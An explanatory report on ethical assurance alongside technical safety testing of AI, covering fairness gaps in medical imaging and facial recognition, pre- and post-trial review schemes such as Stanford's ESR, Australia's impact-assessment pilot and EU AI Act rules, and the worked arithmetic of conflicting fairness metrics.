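# Ethical assurance alongside technical safety testing of AI: fairness and transparency reviews before and after a trial

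## What ethical assurance adds to technical safety testing

Ethical assurance means giving others reasons and evidence to believe that an AI system meets stated ethical goals, such as fairness and transparency. It complements technical safety testing, which measures whether a system performs as specified and avoids causing harm, including when it fails. Both are relevant when a hospital, police force, welfare office or employer wants to try an AI system on real people before deciding whether to adopt it. Technical results alone can be a poor guide to that decision, because a system can do well on average while its errors fall mainly on one group.

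### A good average with uneven errors

CheXzero, a model that reads chest X-rays, is an example. It learned from images paired with radiologists' reports, without disease labels. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared it with three board-certified radiologists on 666 X-rays. The paper measured the model's overall performance by AUC, the chance that it gives a random X-ray with a condition a higher score than a random X-ray without it. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. On three conditions CheXzero scored 0.917, 0.919 and 0.938, level with or ahead of the radiologists.

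A hospital also needs a threshold, the score above which the model reports the condition. Once the researchers had set one, the model's rate of missed disease varied more by sex, age and race than the radiologists' rate did, with an especially large gap between white men and Black women. On a much bigger collection of X-rays from Boston, the model gave more false all-clears, which can delay treatment, to women, Black patients and patients aged 18 to 40.

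These results are compatible because AUC depends only on ranking. If one group's scores are all slightly higher, the ranking within that group stays the same, but more of its healthy patients land above the threshold. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, looked for this pattern in 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant difference in AUC between race groups. But at one hospital, 107 models had a significant race gap in false alarms, with a median of 12 more per 100 X-rays without the condition in the worst-off group than in the best-off. At the other hospital, 54 models did, with a median of 6.

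The same study found no significant race gap in missed disease within either hospital, so it supports Yang and colleagues' particular finding less than their general point that a shared threshold can treat groups differently. But a non-significant result does not prove equality, because the test at the first hospital could typically detect only AUC gaps of about 0.08 or more. Lotfinia and colleagues add that a significant gap "does not mean that the model is unfair". Somebody still has to judge whether the gap is acceptable, given how a false alarm or a missed diagnosis could harm the patient.

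### Working, safe and fair

Before people rely on an AI system, reviewers should ask whether it works, whether it is safe, and whether its use is fair and the people it affects can challenge the result. These are separate questions. A model that misses collapsed lungs equally often in every group of patients may be fair, but it is unsafe. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) also lists safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and "contestability and redress" as separate principles.

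Engineers and officials usually use "safety" in a narrow sense that leaves out some ethical concerns, though the word could be stretched to include them. *Evaluation-driven approach to building safe, fair and reliable AI* (Boban, 2025), a testing framework for UK government departments, defines safety as the ability not to harm life, property or the environment. When police stop the wrong person in the street for a few minutes, they may harm none of these, but the person may still have a serious complaint.

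The Metropolitan Police in London uses cameras that compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist of wanted people. According to the BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* (2025), the force scanned more than three million faces in a year, made 962 arrests and had 10 false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. Officers left four of the ten people alone and spoke to the others for under five minutes. A false alert rate this low is very good by the usual standards of a technical test.

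Eight of the ten people misidentified were Black. The force replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance was not statistically significant. Whether it was significant depends heavily on the ethnic makeup of the people who walked past the cameras. If the system were equally likely to misidentify anyone and half the passers-by were Black, eight or more of ten false alerts would involve Black people about one time in 18. If a fifth were Black, this would happen about one time in 13,000. The 0.0003% figure doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because its denominator is the whole crowd.

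Ethical assurance also concerns whether people can challenge the technology's use. Shaun Thompson, whom the cameras wrongly identified in February 2024, joined the campaign group Big Brother Watch in a legal action against the Metropolitan Police. The force has since won a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body acted lawfully, and has reported a later figure of 12 false alerts in a year. A ruling on lawfulness does not show how the people falsely flagged compare with the crowd.

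### The trial and its two reviews

A trial is a time-limited use of a system under realistic or real conditions, before a decision on wider use. The EU's AI Act has a close equivalent called "testing in real-world conditions". The European Commission's *Article 3* page, which reproduces the Act's definitions, describes this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation. The plan for such a test must cover its aims, methods, location, participants, duration and monitoring.

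A pre-trial review examines the planned trial's ethical risks and safeguards, and the reviewers may set conditions or stop the trial. A post-trial review compares what happened with what the organisers promised, and leads to a decision to adopt the system, change it or stop.

Before a hospital tries a model like CheXzero, reviewers could ask for its miss rates by sex and race, insist that a radiologist still read every X-ray the model clears, and ask what the hospital will tell patients. They might also write down how large a gap in miss rates between groups would end the trial, which is harder to do honestly once the results are in. After the trial, reviewers would check the actual gap against that limit and find out whether radiologists kept reading the cleared X-rays throughout the trial.

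### Testing, evaluation and assurance

People often use "testing", "evaluation" and "assurance" interchangeably. Boban distinguishes them: "Testing generates the evidence, evaluation interprets it in context, and assurance gives confidence". In the hospital, testing would cover the whole arrangement around the model, including whether images arrive intact and whether the result reaches the right doctor. Evaluation would cover how well the model itself reads X-rays, and for whom. Assurance would give the hospital's board, a regulator or a patient grounds to rely on the answers.

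The framework distinguishes testing from evaluation both by object (the whole system or the model inside it) and by role (producing evidence or interpreting it), and these criteria don't always agree. Counting a model's errors, for example, is testing by role because it produces evidence, but evaluation by object because it concerns the model. The step from evidence to confidence is the part of the distinction worth keeping, because it involves persuading someone outside the technical team.

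The framework illustrates a fairness result with a system that misses 5% of true cases in one group and 9% in another. A test can establish those rates, but not whether a gap of four percentage points is tolerable. That depends on the consequences of a missed case, what the alternative is and who has agreed to bear the difference. Under the framework, technical staff should review such results with policy and legal staff, and consciously sign off any remaining disparity with a rationale. Ethical assurance largely consists of producing that rationale in a form others can inspect and challenge.

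The term "assurance" came from accountancy. The UK government guidance defines it as measuring, evaluating and communicating something about a system, process or organisation, which for AI is its trustworthiness. Because the definition includes communicating, a team that has satisfied itself about fairness but not shared its findings has not yet provided assurance.

### Where the practice came from

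Ethical assurance comes partly from safety engineering. In fields such as nuclear power and aviation, developers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York developed a notation for drawing these arguments as diagrams, so that a regulator could see which evidence supported which claim. *Ethical Assurance* (Burr and Leslie, 2021) applies this method to ethical goals. It defines ethical assurance as the use of structured argument to give others reviewable grounds for believing claims about a system's ethical properties.

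They extend the method because a power station can run safely and reliably while polluting its surroundings. They concede in a footnote that pollution could count as a safety matter, but argue that in practice the people who write safety cases tend to follow their industry's technical and legal standards and leave out whatever those standards omit. They cite guidance on machine learning that counts a requirement such as interpretability (whether people can understand how a model reached its output) as a safety requirement only if it has a clear link to a safety outcome. A patient's wish to know why a model put her at the back of the queue might not qualify.

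Burr and Leslie also want affected people to help build the argument, partly to guard against "ethics washing", where an organisation advertises principles that do not affect its conduct. Their article describes and illustrates a method but does not compare projects that used it with projects that did not.

Ethical assurance also has roots in research ethics, which developed in response to abuse. *Looking before we leap* (2022), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, traces this history from the Nuremberg Code of 1947, which followed the trials of Nazi doctors, through the World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki in 1964. The declaration's 1975 revision made independent committees responsible for weighing the risks to people in medical studies. In the United States, the National Research Act of 1974 required committee approval for human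 research funded by the federal health department. The Belmont Report of 1979 then set out principles of respect for persons, beneficence and justice, after the Tuskegee study, in which US government researchers had deceived Black men with syphilis and withheld the cure. In Britain, research ethics committees began informally in the health service around 1966.

Unlike the author of a safety case, these committees can refuse permission. But their founders designed them to protect study participants, so they look at consent, privacy and the risk to each subject, and usually leave aside the people whom a finished product may later affect. US rules exempt some research on public or reused data, including the benchmark datasets that developers commonly use to build and test models. A project can therefore avoid review because it has no participants, and still produce a system that sorts millions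 of people.

The other weakness is timing, because the committees typically review a proposal once, before the work begins, and make no further checks after approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute drew on workshops with 42 people from research institutions and on eight interviews, which is enough evidence to describe common complaints but not to estimate how often reviews fail. It also names image-recognition projects that had passed institutional review and claimed to detect homosexuality or criminality from faces. It recommends reviewing high-risk projects at several stages.

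### When each check takes place

The timeline below combines the stages of the UK testing framework with the two reviews. The first row includes an impact assessment, which is a structured written account of whom a system could affect, how, and what its owners will do about it.

| Stage | Technical checks | Ethical checks |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Set targets for accuracy and error | Write the impact assessment; consult affected people |
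| Building | Check the data; measure accuracy on unseen cases | Compare errors across groups |
| Before the trial | Test the whole system, its failures and its off switch | Pre-trial review: approve, set conditions or stop |
| During the trial | Monitor faults, accuracy and staff overrides | Monitor who bears the errors; answer complaints |
| After the trial | Compare results with the targets | Post-trial review: adopt, change or stop |
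| Wider use | Watch for declining accuracy; retest after updates | Repeat the group comparisons; act on incidents |

The table departs from Boban's framework on the timing of the ethical review. Boban puts an impact assessment at the start but pairs the later ethical review with user acceptance testing as "the final gate before deployment", after a validation phase that can include pilots with users. A department that followed this order literally could expose real people to a system before its ethics panel had looked at the plan, so a pre-trial review has to come before any such pilot.

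A review before the trial can't identify every harm, though. Burr and Leslie discuss Collingridge's dilemma, named after the writer David Collingridge. A technology's harms are hard to foresee before it is in use, and hard to trace and undo afterwards. A trial partly resolves this by providing evidence about real use while the organisation can still abandon the technology. That only works if someone with the authority to reject the technology reviews the evidence after the trial.

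### How to tell whether it matters

All this takes time and money. Does adding ethical review change what organisations build, stop or use, and how could one tell?

Completed impact assessments are weak evidence that ethical review affects a project, because a team can fill in a form about a system it would have launched anyway. Approval rates are ambiguous. A committee that approves everything may be approving proposals without scrutiny, or its existence may have deterred people from submitting the worst ones. A dated change, such as a moved threshold or a cancelled trial, is more informative if a record connects the decision to the review. Even then, the technical team might have made the same change without the review, and only a comparison with similar projects that had no ethical review could show otherwise.

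Changing a decision also doesn't necessarily improve anyone's life. If a hospital drops a biased X-ray model, its patients benefit only if whoever reads the X-rays instead serves them better. In the comparison by Yang and colleagues, the radiologists did have smaller gaps between groups, but a welfare office or a police force can't assume the same of its own staff without measuring their errors too.

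## The review before a trial begins

Universities, governments and hospitals run pre-trial reviews under different names, but the steps are much the same. For example, a clinic might want to try a system that checks retinal photographs for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes.

### From description to decision

The organisers first describe the use: what the system does, which patients it will examine, who acts on its output, and for how long. This gives reviewers a definite plan to hold them to. A description of the model alone is inadequate, because the same eye-screening model poses different risks in a clinic with an ophthalmologist next door than in one where the nearest is a day's travel away. At Stanford University, an ethics panel has reviewed more than 160 proposals for AI research. Stanford HAI (2024), the university's institute for human-centred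 AI, reported in a letter to the US National Science Foundation that examining a technology in the setting where people would use it was more productive than examining it alone.

A description can also go out of date if the supplier updates the model during the trial. The MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), a guide for US committees that review medical research, therefore has reviewers find out whether a model is "locked" or keeps learning, and agree in advance which changes would trigger another review.

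The organisers next list the people affected. For the clinic, the list would include patients with and without the disease, the nurses who take the photographs, and patients who wait longer for an eye doctor because the system refers so many others. Organisers who write the list alone may overlook people whose lives they know little about. They can reduce that risk by consulting outsiders, as Amsterdam did before it tried a model for detecting welfare fraud.

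For each group, the organisers then record what could go wrong, how likely it is and how much harm it would do. They may be too optimistic about their own project. Some schemes let a project skip the rest of the review if its organisers rate it low-risk. A wrong rating is then particularly serious, because nobody looks at the project again.

Each serious risk needs a safeguard and a named person responsible for it. The reviewers judge whether the risk that remains after the safeguards (the residual risk) is acceptable. A team may state a principle without explaining how it will be put into practice. In an example from Stanford HAI, researchers worry that doctors will rely too heavily on an AI adviser, and promise to augment doctors' decisions rather than replace them. The panel would want to know how the design achieves this. In the eye clinic, an ophthalmologist could reread a random tenth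 of the photographs that the system clears, which would also give the clinic an estimate of missed cases.

The organisers should set the criteria for success and for stopping the trial before they see any results. *Ethics of Autonomous AI Clinical Trials* used the Delphi method, in which researchers survey experts in several rounds to find out where they agree. The experts strongly agreed that an evaluation of AI eye screening must first compare it with the care an ophthalmologist would give. They also wanted to judge its social value by what different populations gain and lose, such as how many people in each get a diagnosis.

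A stopping rule doesn't help if the trial is too small to trigger it. In the UK testing framework's example, a system misses 5% of true cases in one group and 9% in another. To have an 80% chance of detecting that gap at the usual 5% significance level, the clinic would need about 630 people with the disease in each group. If one patient in ten has the disease, that means screening about 6,300 patients per group. With only 100 true cases in each group, the trial would detect the gap about one time in five. Reviewers can reverse the burden of proof, so that the clinic may adopt the system only if the results rule out a gap above the agreed limit. This protects patients even when the trial is too small to detect such a gap.

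The panel questions the organisers and records their answers. Kusterbeck (2024), in *Ethical Considerations for Validating AI Tools in Clinical Trials*, lists questions from a regulatory director at a US medical research institute, including whether the developers' data represent the patients in the trial and whether a clinician can ignore the system's output. This step fails if the panel can't understand the answers or spends its time on the wording of the application.

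If the answers leave a problem unsolved, the panel can set conditions, such as an interpreter for Spanish-speaking patients when they give consent. Each condition needs a deadline and somebody to check it, or it is only advice. The panel then records whether the trial may start, must wait or may not go ahead, and who took responsibility for the decision. The decision has little force if the panel cannot delay the trial, or if the clinic has already signed a contract to buy the system. *Why research ethics should add retrospective review* (Dawson, Lignou and colleagues, 2019) warns that ethics approval has become a "tick box" exercise for some researchers, and argues for another review after the research.

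### Stanford's review as a condition of funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review has power because it can hold up funding. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), who describe its first year in *ESR*, set it up because most AI research at the university went ahead without review by its institutional review board (the US term for a research ethics committee). Federal rules limit these boards to research on human subjects and state that a board "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained" in the research.

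Bernstein and colleagues wanted to reach every team, including those with no interest in ethics, before the teams had settled on their data and methods. Most researchers want grants, so Stanford HAI agreed not to release money from its AI grant competitions until a team had completed the review.

Each team submits a statement of at least a page with its grant proposal. The statement describes the project's risks to society, to groups within it, and to the rest of the world. It must also set out principles that researchers in the field should follow to reduce these risks, and the design decisions that put those principles into practice. The organisers added this requirement because early statements tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

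The institute first judges proposals on merit and sends the panel only those it wants to fund. At least two academics read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a complementary perspective. They write comments and rate their concern from 1 to 5. The researchers don't see the score, which the panel's chairs use to decide which proposals to discuss at a meeting. Some teams can then go ahead at once. Others have to reply to the comments and may go through several rounds. According to the scheme's website, Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*, this exchange takes one to two weeks. The panel can recommend against funding, but the institute makes the final decision.

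In the first year the panel reviewed 41 proposals, six for large grants and 35 for smaller "seed" grants. It required a reply from all six large projects and ten of the small ones, and eventually recommended all 41. A 100% approval rate is not very informative by itself, so the commitments matter more.

One large project planned AI tutors for schools. The panel asked whether the tutors would displace teachers and how the team would recruit students from different backgrounds for its data. It also worried that a tutor rewarded for keeping students engaged would learn to neglect those most likely to drop out. The team committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present and to testing the tutors with diverse groups. It had not yet solved the reward problem, which was part of the research, but promised to work with experts in educational equity.

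Another team planned sensors to detect stress at work. Its statement recognised that oppressive employers could use them for surveillance, but offered no specific safeguard. After a discussion with one of the chairs, the team promised to explain the design's privacy protections, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel considered this appropriate to the level of risk. The promise still seems a weak safeguard, because an employer who uses the technology can ignore the papers.

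Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered a survey afterwards. Of the respondents, 58% said the review had influenced their project's design. Stanford University gives a 95% interval of 37% to 77%, which fits 15 of 26 people. Every respondent was willing to submit to the review again (interval 87% to 100%), but among those whom the panel had not required to reply, 37% would submit again only if they had to.

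Interviews with 16 researchers were less encouraging. Only four could name a concrete change they had made, though one of them was considering rebuilding the whole project around privacy. Six more expected the review to shape projects that had barely begun. One of the rest had already collected the data that worried the panel, and another called the last of several rounds of replies "busy work".

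These reports can't show that the review reduced harm. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the researchers' attitudes or behaviour beforehand, and that a few had applied for the grant because it came with an ethics review. Those researchers might have made the same changes anyway. Researchers who disliked the process may also have been less likely to answer the survey, and the 95% interval doesn't account for that. The survey also didn't measure what happened to the people the projects affected.

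A better study would have a comparison group. Stanford could, for example, choose at random which low-risk proposals receive the panel's comments. Outside experts who didn't know which proposals had received comments could then compare the safeguards in the final designs and, later, the effects on the people involved. With a few dozen projects a year, differences in design would be much easier to detect than differences in harm.

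The panel's written comments provide better evidence for a narrower claim, that outside readers notice ethical issues that research teams miss. For 26 of the 35 seed projects, panel members raised an issue that the researchers' statement had not mentioned. The researchers most often discussed whether their data or participants were representative, while the panel most often raised harm to particular groups. It is harder to tell how much the issues the panel added mattered, and one researcher complained that the comments did not indicate this.

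The organisers have since added a template to the statement, after researchers asked for more guidance than the original brief prompt gave them. It includes questions such as what could go wrong if the tool malfunctions. Panel members tended to act like peer reviewers in the first year, and Stanford HAI now describes their role as coaching. By November 2024, Stanford HAI had found a risk of bias in 80% of projects, of deliberate misuse in 61%, and of worsening existing inequities in 60%.

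In the later years, one team was building a model to predict which new chemicals are toxic. While writing their statement, the researchers realised that somebody could use the model to develop poisons. They consulted federal policymakers and industry, found the existing guidance inadequate, and voluntarily returned to the panel for help. Stanford HAI acknowledges that such reviews need extra time and expertise, and suggests that a large funder could add one or two people to its existing panels rather than create separate ones. Its letter does not compare reviewed projects with unreviewed ones, so the effect on harm remains unknown.

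### Australia's pilot of an impact assessment

In late 2024, Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) ran a three-month pilot of an AI impact assessment, a review for government officials who want to use AI in their own agencies. According to the DTA's *Context, data and rationale*, 21 agencies took part, from small specialised bodies to very large operational ones, and assessed 43 uses of AI. Some agencies had run AI systems for years, while others had none.

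Officials had to explain how they would define and measure fairness for their particular use, and how they would make it transparent, explainable and open to challenge. They were left to choose the fairness metric themselves, and that choice can determine whether the system appears fair. The assessment began with three short sections that produced a risk rating. Officials could stop there if the use was low-risk, but had to complete eight more sections, including a legal review, if it was medium- or high-risk.

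The pilot mostly tested the early, easier sections of the assessment. For 22 of the 43 uses, the assessment stopped after the first three sections. For 14 it went further, and the agencies did not specify the type of assessment for the other seven. None of the 14 finished every section, and none completed the legal review. The DTA also studied how officials found the process rather than what they wrote, so its results don't show whether their plans for measuring fairness were any good.

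Participants had most difficulty with the risk assessment and the legal review. The DTA suggests that officials unfamiliar with AI may have rated some risky uses as low-risk, so those uses never received the longer assessment. This is a serious weakness because the first step decides how much scrutiny follows. The workload was generally modest. In nearly 90% of the 23 surveys returned, agencies reported that filling in the document took five working days or less. But one assessment took more than 20 working days and involved over 20 officials.

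In about two-thirds of the surveys, respondents said the assessment had identified risks that existing processes would have missed, and in 41% they said it had led to changes in the project. The DTA does not describe these changes, which could include anything from a revised paragraph to an abandoned system. As at Stanford, there was no comparison group.

The DTA proposed to revise the risk and legal sections and to make impact assessments mandatory, with some flexibility for different agencies. It found no strong case for a central body to oversee high-risk uses, because agencies had reported only two. So few reports are weak evidence for or against such a body, particularly if some officials had underestimated their risks.

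### What research ethics committees cover

Under US rules, whether a research ethics committee must review an AI trial depends largely on whether the trial counts as research with human subjects. Committees using the MRCT Center framework check whether the project is a systematic investigation meant to produce generalisable knowledge, whether it involves living people or their identifiable data, and whether it qualifies for an exemption. If the project poses more than minimal risk, the full committee must review it.

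A hospital that tries the eye-screening system only to improve its own service would generally not need this review, because US rules don't usually treat local quality improvement as research. If the hospital also wanted to apply the lessons more widely, the same trial might need approval, even though the risk to patients would be the same.

Once a trial falls under a committee's review, the framework covers fairness and transparency in some detail. Reviewers check whether the developers' data represent the people the system will assess, and whether participants need a smartphone or internet access. They also consider how to tell participants about the AI, and whether it is ever acceptable not to. Participants should know that if they withdraw, the developers cannot remove their data from an algorithm already trained on it. The document is guidance, and the MRCT Center presents no evidence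 on whether committees that use it make better decisions.

Investigators who run trials face ethical problems beyond consent and privacy. Youssef, Nichol and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical Considerations in the Design and Conduct of Clinical Trials of Artificial Intelligence*, interviewed 11 people involved in designing trials of AI screening for diabetic retinopathy. Kusterbeck reports that the interviewees' main difficulties were selecting participants fairly, measuring social value, establishing scientific validity, and weighing risks against benefits for different groups of patients.

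Some of the investigators described algorithms trained on US data and then used in poorer countries, where conditions were very different. Others worried about patients who would receive a diagnosis but have no access to an eye specialist to treat them. A trial could satisfy every rule on consent and data protection and still diagnose people who won't be treated. Eleven interviews about one disease can't establish how common this is, but reviewers can easily ask about it before a trial begins.

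The University of Oxford began to examine its ethics process in 2023, as more AI projects reached its committees. *Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) reports on a half-day workshop the university held in March 2024 with researchers and committee members. Participants generally agreed that the existing principles and committees were a good basis for reviewing AI. Their main worry was speed, since the best technique for a study may change between approval and the start of the work. Some also feared that committees would treat every project using AI as high-risk, including one that only used a model to turn research findings into art.

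The workshop produced seven recommendations, including criteria for high- and low-risk AI research, training for committee members, and a trial of "rolling review" for projects likely to change. When the article was written, Oxford was setting up a specialist advisory panel and a register of AI studies, and was monitoring applications to see whether rolling review would help. Kerasidou and colleagues don't yet report whether any of these measures has changed a decision.

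The workshop made less progress on wider social and environmental effects. Participants had no guidance on how to weigh a project's energy use against its value, or on who should do so. Kerasidou and colleagues suggest that funders and the bodies that approve new technologies may be better placed to consider these questions. In Stanford's scheme a funder does this, though the scheme relies on the judgment of academics from one university.

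### What EU law requires

EU law requires some parts of a pre-trial review. The AI Act exempts research and testing done before a system reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that the 2026 amendments kept this provision.

Article 60 of the EU AI Act governs real-world tests of "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many systems for hiring, credit scoring, welfare and policing. It applies to tests outside regulatory sandboxes, in which an authority supervises the development and testing of a new system. The developer must send its testing plan to the national market surveillance authority and obtain approval. Unless national law rules out approval by default, a plan is approved if the authority does not reply within 30 days, even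 if no one has examined it.

The test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it once by up to six more. Participants must give informed consent and can withdraw at any time without giving a reason. Qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. For law enforcement, police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people concerned, and the police must delete their data afterwards. Article 60 doesn't create an ethics panel, but it leaves in place any ethical review that other EU or national laws require.

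Article 27 separately requires some organisations that use a high-risk system, rather than its developer, to carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment. The duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, lenders that score people's creditworthiness, and insurers that use AI to price life or health cover. Before first using the system, they must describe how, when and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected and what harm those people could suffer. They must also set out how staff will oversee the system and what the organisation will do if something goes wrong, including how it will handle complaints.

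The EU postponed many of the Act's duties in July 2026 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved most of the rules for high-risk systems, including Article 27, from August 2026 to later dates. It also extended Article 60's testing rules to AI in several kinds of product regulated by other EU safety laws. The extended rules start on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation extending real-world testing*. The other dates below match European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026.

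| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Real-world testing under Article 60 | 2 August 2026 |
| Each member state must have a regulatory sandbox in operation | 2 August 2027 |
| Fundamental rights impact assessments under Article 27 | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, a developer needs approval to test a high-risk hiring or welfare system on real people, but the AI Act does not yet require the organisation that later uses the system to assess its effect on people's rights. Data protection law may already require an impact assessment for the personal data involved. Once the AI Act's own requirement applies, under Article 27, the organisation will be able to reuse the relevant parts of that assessment.

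The two duties will remain separate even after December 2027. Because Article 27 concerns an organisation's use of a system, a developer could complete a real-world test before anyone has to write a fundamental rights assessment. The organisation must then notify the market surveillance authority of the assessment's results, but it does not need the authority's approval to use the system. A city or hospital that wants the assessment to influence a trial will have to write it earlier than the Act requires and give somebody the power to act on it.

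## Measuring fairness in a test

Reviewers who want a system's error rates by group have to choose which rates to ask for. Fairness metrics use different denominators, so a system can look fair on one and unfair on another.

### Four outcomes and five metrics

Suppose a welfare office uses a model to flag benefit claims that may contain an error. The model flags a claim or it doesn't, and the claim contains an error or it doesn't, so there are four possible outcomes.

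| | The model flags the person | The model does not flag the person |
|---|---|---|
| The person has the property | True positive | False negative |
| The person lacks the property | False positive | True negative |

Testers count the people in each cell, separately for each group, and calculate the metrics from the counts.

| Metric | Calculation | Whose interest it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
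| Selection rate | All flags ÷ everyone in the group | People competing for what a flag brings, such as a job interview |
| False positive rate | False positives ÷ everyone who lacks the property | People who have done nothing to warrant a flag |
| False negative rate | False negatives ÷ everyone who has the property | People who need what a flag brings, such as treatment |
| False discovery rate | False positives ÷ all flags | People with a flag against them, whom an official may presume guilty |
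| False positive share | False positives ÷ everyone in the group | The group as a whole, which bears the mistaken investigations |

Which error does more harm depends on what a flag leads to. In a loan example in *Fair by design* (Kaas, Burr and colleagues, 2024), a false positive is an applicant who gets a loan the lender should have refused, so the people with a grievance are the false negatives, who were refused a loan they should have got. *The Possibility of Fairness* (Bell, Bynum and colleagues, 2023) describes a hypothetical school that flags struggling pupils for extra tutoring. The school would want similar false negative rates across groups, so that it doesn't miss a larger share of the pupils who need help in one group than in another.

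The selection rate is the easiest metric to calculate, because it doesn't require finding out who truly has the property. US employment regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the most-favoured group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and New York City's law on hiring software uses a similar ratio. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) traces the 80% convention into fairness research generally. But Kaas and colleagues point out that an employer can reach equal selection rates on paper by picking people from one group just to make up the numbers.

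The false positive share is a less common measure, though Amsterdam focused on it for its welfare fraud model. It can be high in a group simply because few members have the property, which leaves more people for the model to flag by mistake.

Suppose the welfare office has two groups of 1,000 claimants. One claim in ten contains an error in group A, and three in ten do in group B. In both groups, the model catches 80% of the faulty claims and wrongly flags 10% of the correct ones.

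| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty claims (base rate) | 100 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
| True positives | 80 | 240 |
| False negatives | 20 | 60 |
| False positives | 90 | 70 |
| True negatives | 810 | 630 |
| Selection rate | 17% | 31% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 10% |
| False negative rate | 20% | 20% |
| False discovery rate | 53% | 23% |
| False positive share | 9% | 7% |

The model has the same error rates in both groups, but its flags are right 47% of the time in group A and 77% in group B. People in group A can correctly object that most flags in their group are wrong, and people in group B that the office investigates nearly twice as many of them as of group A.

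### Why the metrics conflict

The office might try to make its flags equally reliable. Call a group's base rate *p*. Out of *N* people, the true positives number *N* × *p* × (1 − FNR), where FNR is the false negative rate, and the false positives number *N* × (1 − *p*) × FPR, where FPR is the false positive rate. The false discovery rate (FDR) fixes the ratio between them: if 23% of flags are wrong, there are 23 false positives for every 77 true ones. Putting these together gives an equation that Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, states in a slightly different form:

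$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{\text{FDR}}{1-\text{FDR}} \times (1-\text{FNR})$$

The first factor depends only on the group. It is 0.11 in group A (10 ÷ 90) and 0.43 in group B (30 ÷ 70). If the groups have the same false discovery and false negative rates, their false positive rates must therefore differ almost fourfold. For 77% of flags in group A to be correct while still catching 80 faulty claims, the office would have to cut its false positives there from 90 to 23. The false positive rate would then be 2.6% in group A and 10% in group B. An honest claimant in group B would be nearly four times as likely to be investigated as one in group A, and could reasonably ask why.

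The dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, followed this pattern. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS rated Black people high-risk nearly twice as often as white people. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova analysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and found that both were right. The reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. According to the equation, that difference alone would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS missed a smaller share of the Black defendants who reoffended.

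The base rates may themselves be inaccurate. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) describes such tools as predicting future arrest. If police arrest people in one group more readily for the same conduct, the recorded base rates will differ by more than people's behaviour does, and nobody can tell this from the equation. A welfare office has the same problem if it finds errors only in the claims it chooses to investigate.

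Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a version of the conflict arises in the scores themselves, before anyone sets a threshold. Their version involves three conditions. The scores should be calibrated within each group, so that about 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the property. The average score among people who have the property should be the same in both groups, and so should the average among people who lack it.

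A short calculation shows why these conditions conflict. Let *y* be the average score of people with the property and *x* the average score of people without it. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate *p*, so *p* = *py* + (1 − *p*)*x*, which rearranges to *x* = (1 − *y*) × *p* ÷ (1 − *p*). In group A, *x* must be 0.11 × (1 − *y*), and in group B it must be 0.43 × (1 − *y*). Both equations can hold for the same *x* and *y* only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, which means the model never makes a mistake. Otherwise, the conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal base rates. The same proof applies when a human official assigns the scores.

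### What the conflict leaves open

These results rule out equality on every metric at once, but a team can still improve several metrics together. Suppose the welfare office buys a better model that still catches 80% of faulty claims but wrongly flags only 18 people in group A and 49 in group B. The false positive rates fall to 2% and 7%, and 82% of flags in group A and 83% in group B are correct. Fewer people in each group are wrongly flagged, and the gap between the groups in the share of correct flags shrinks from 30 percentage points to about one. Honest claimants in group B still have a weaker but valid complaint, because they are 3.5 times as likely as those in group A to face an investigation.

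Bell and colleagues studied how often such compromises exist. When they allowed the groups to differ by up to five percentage points on the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the reliability of flags, many combinations became possible, even with base rates up to 20 points apart. On real data, they found workable selections for most of the cases they list, but none for a Ukrainian school exam with base rates of 27% among rural pupils and 9% among urban ones.

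Their search used the true outcomes to pick people, so it showed that a fair selection exists, but not that a model could find it in advance. *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) goes further and presents working classifiers that roughly meet three conflicting criteria on two standard datasets, one of them COMPAS. However, the tolerances can't be reduced to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that any system close enough to meeting all their conditions must be close to perfect prediction or to equal base rates.

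A tolerance in percentage points also suits common errors better than rare ones. False positive rates of 0.04% and 4% fall within a five-point tolerance, even though the second is a hundred times the first.

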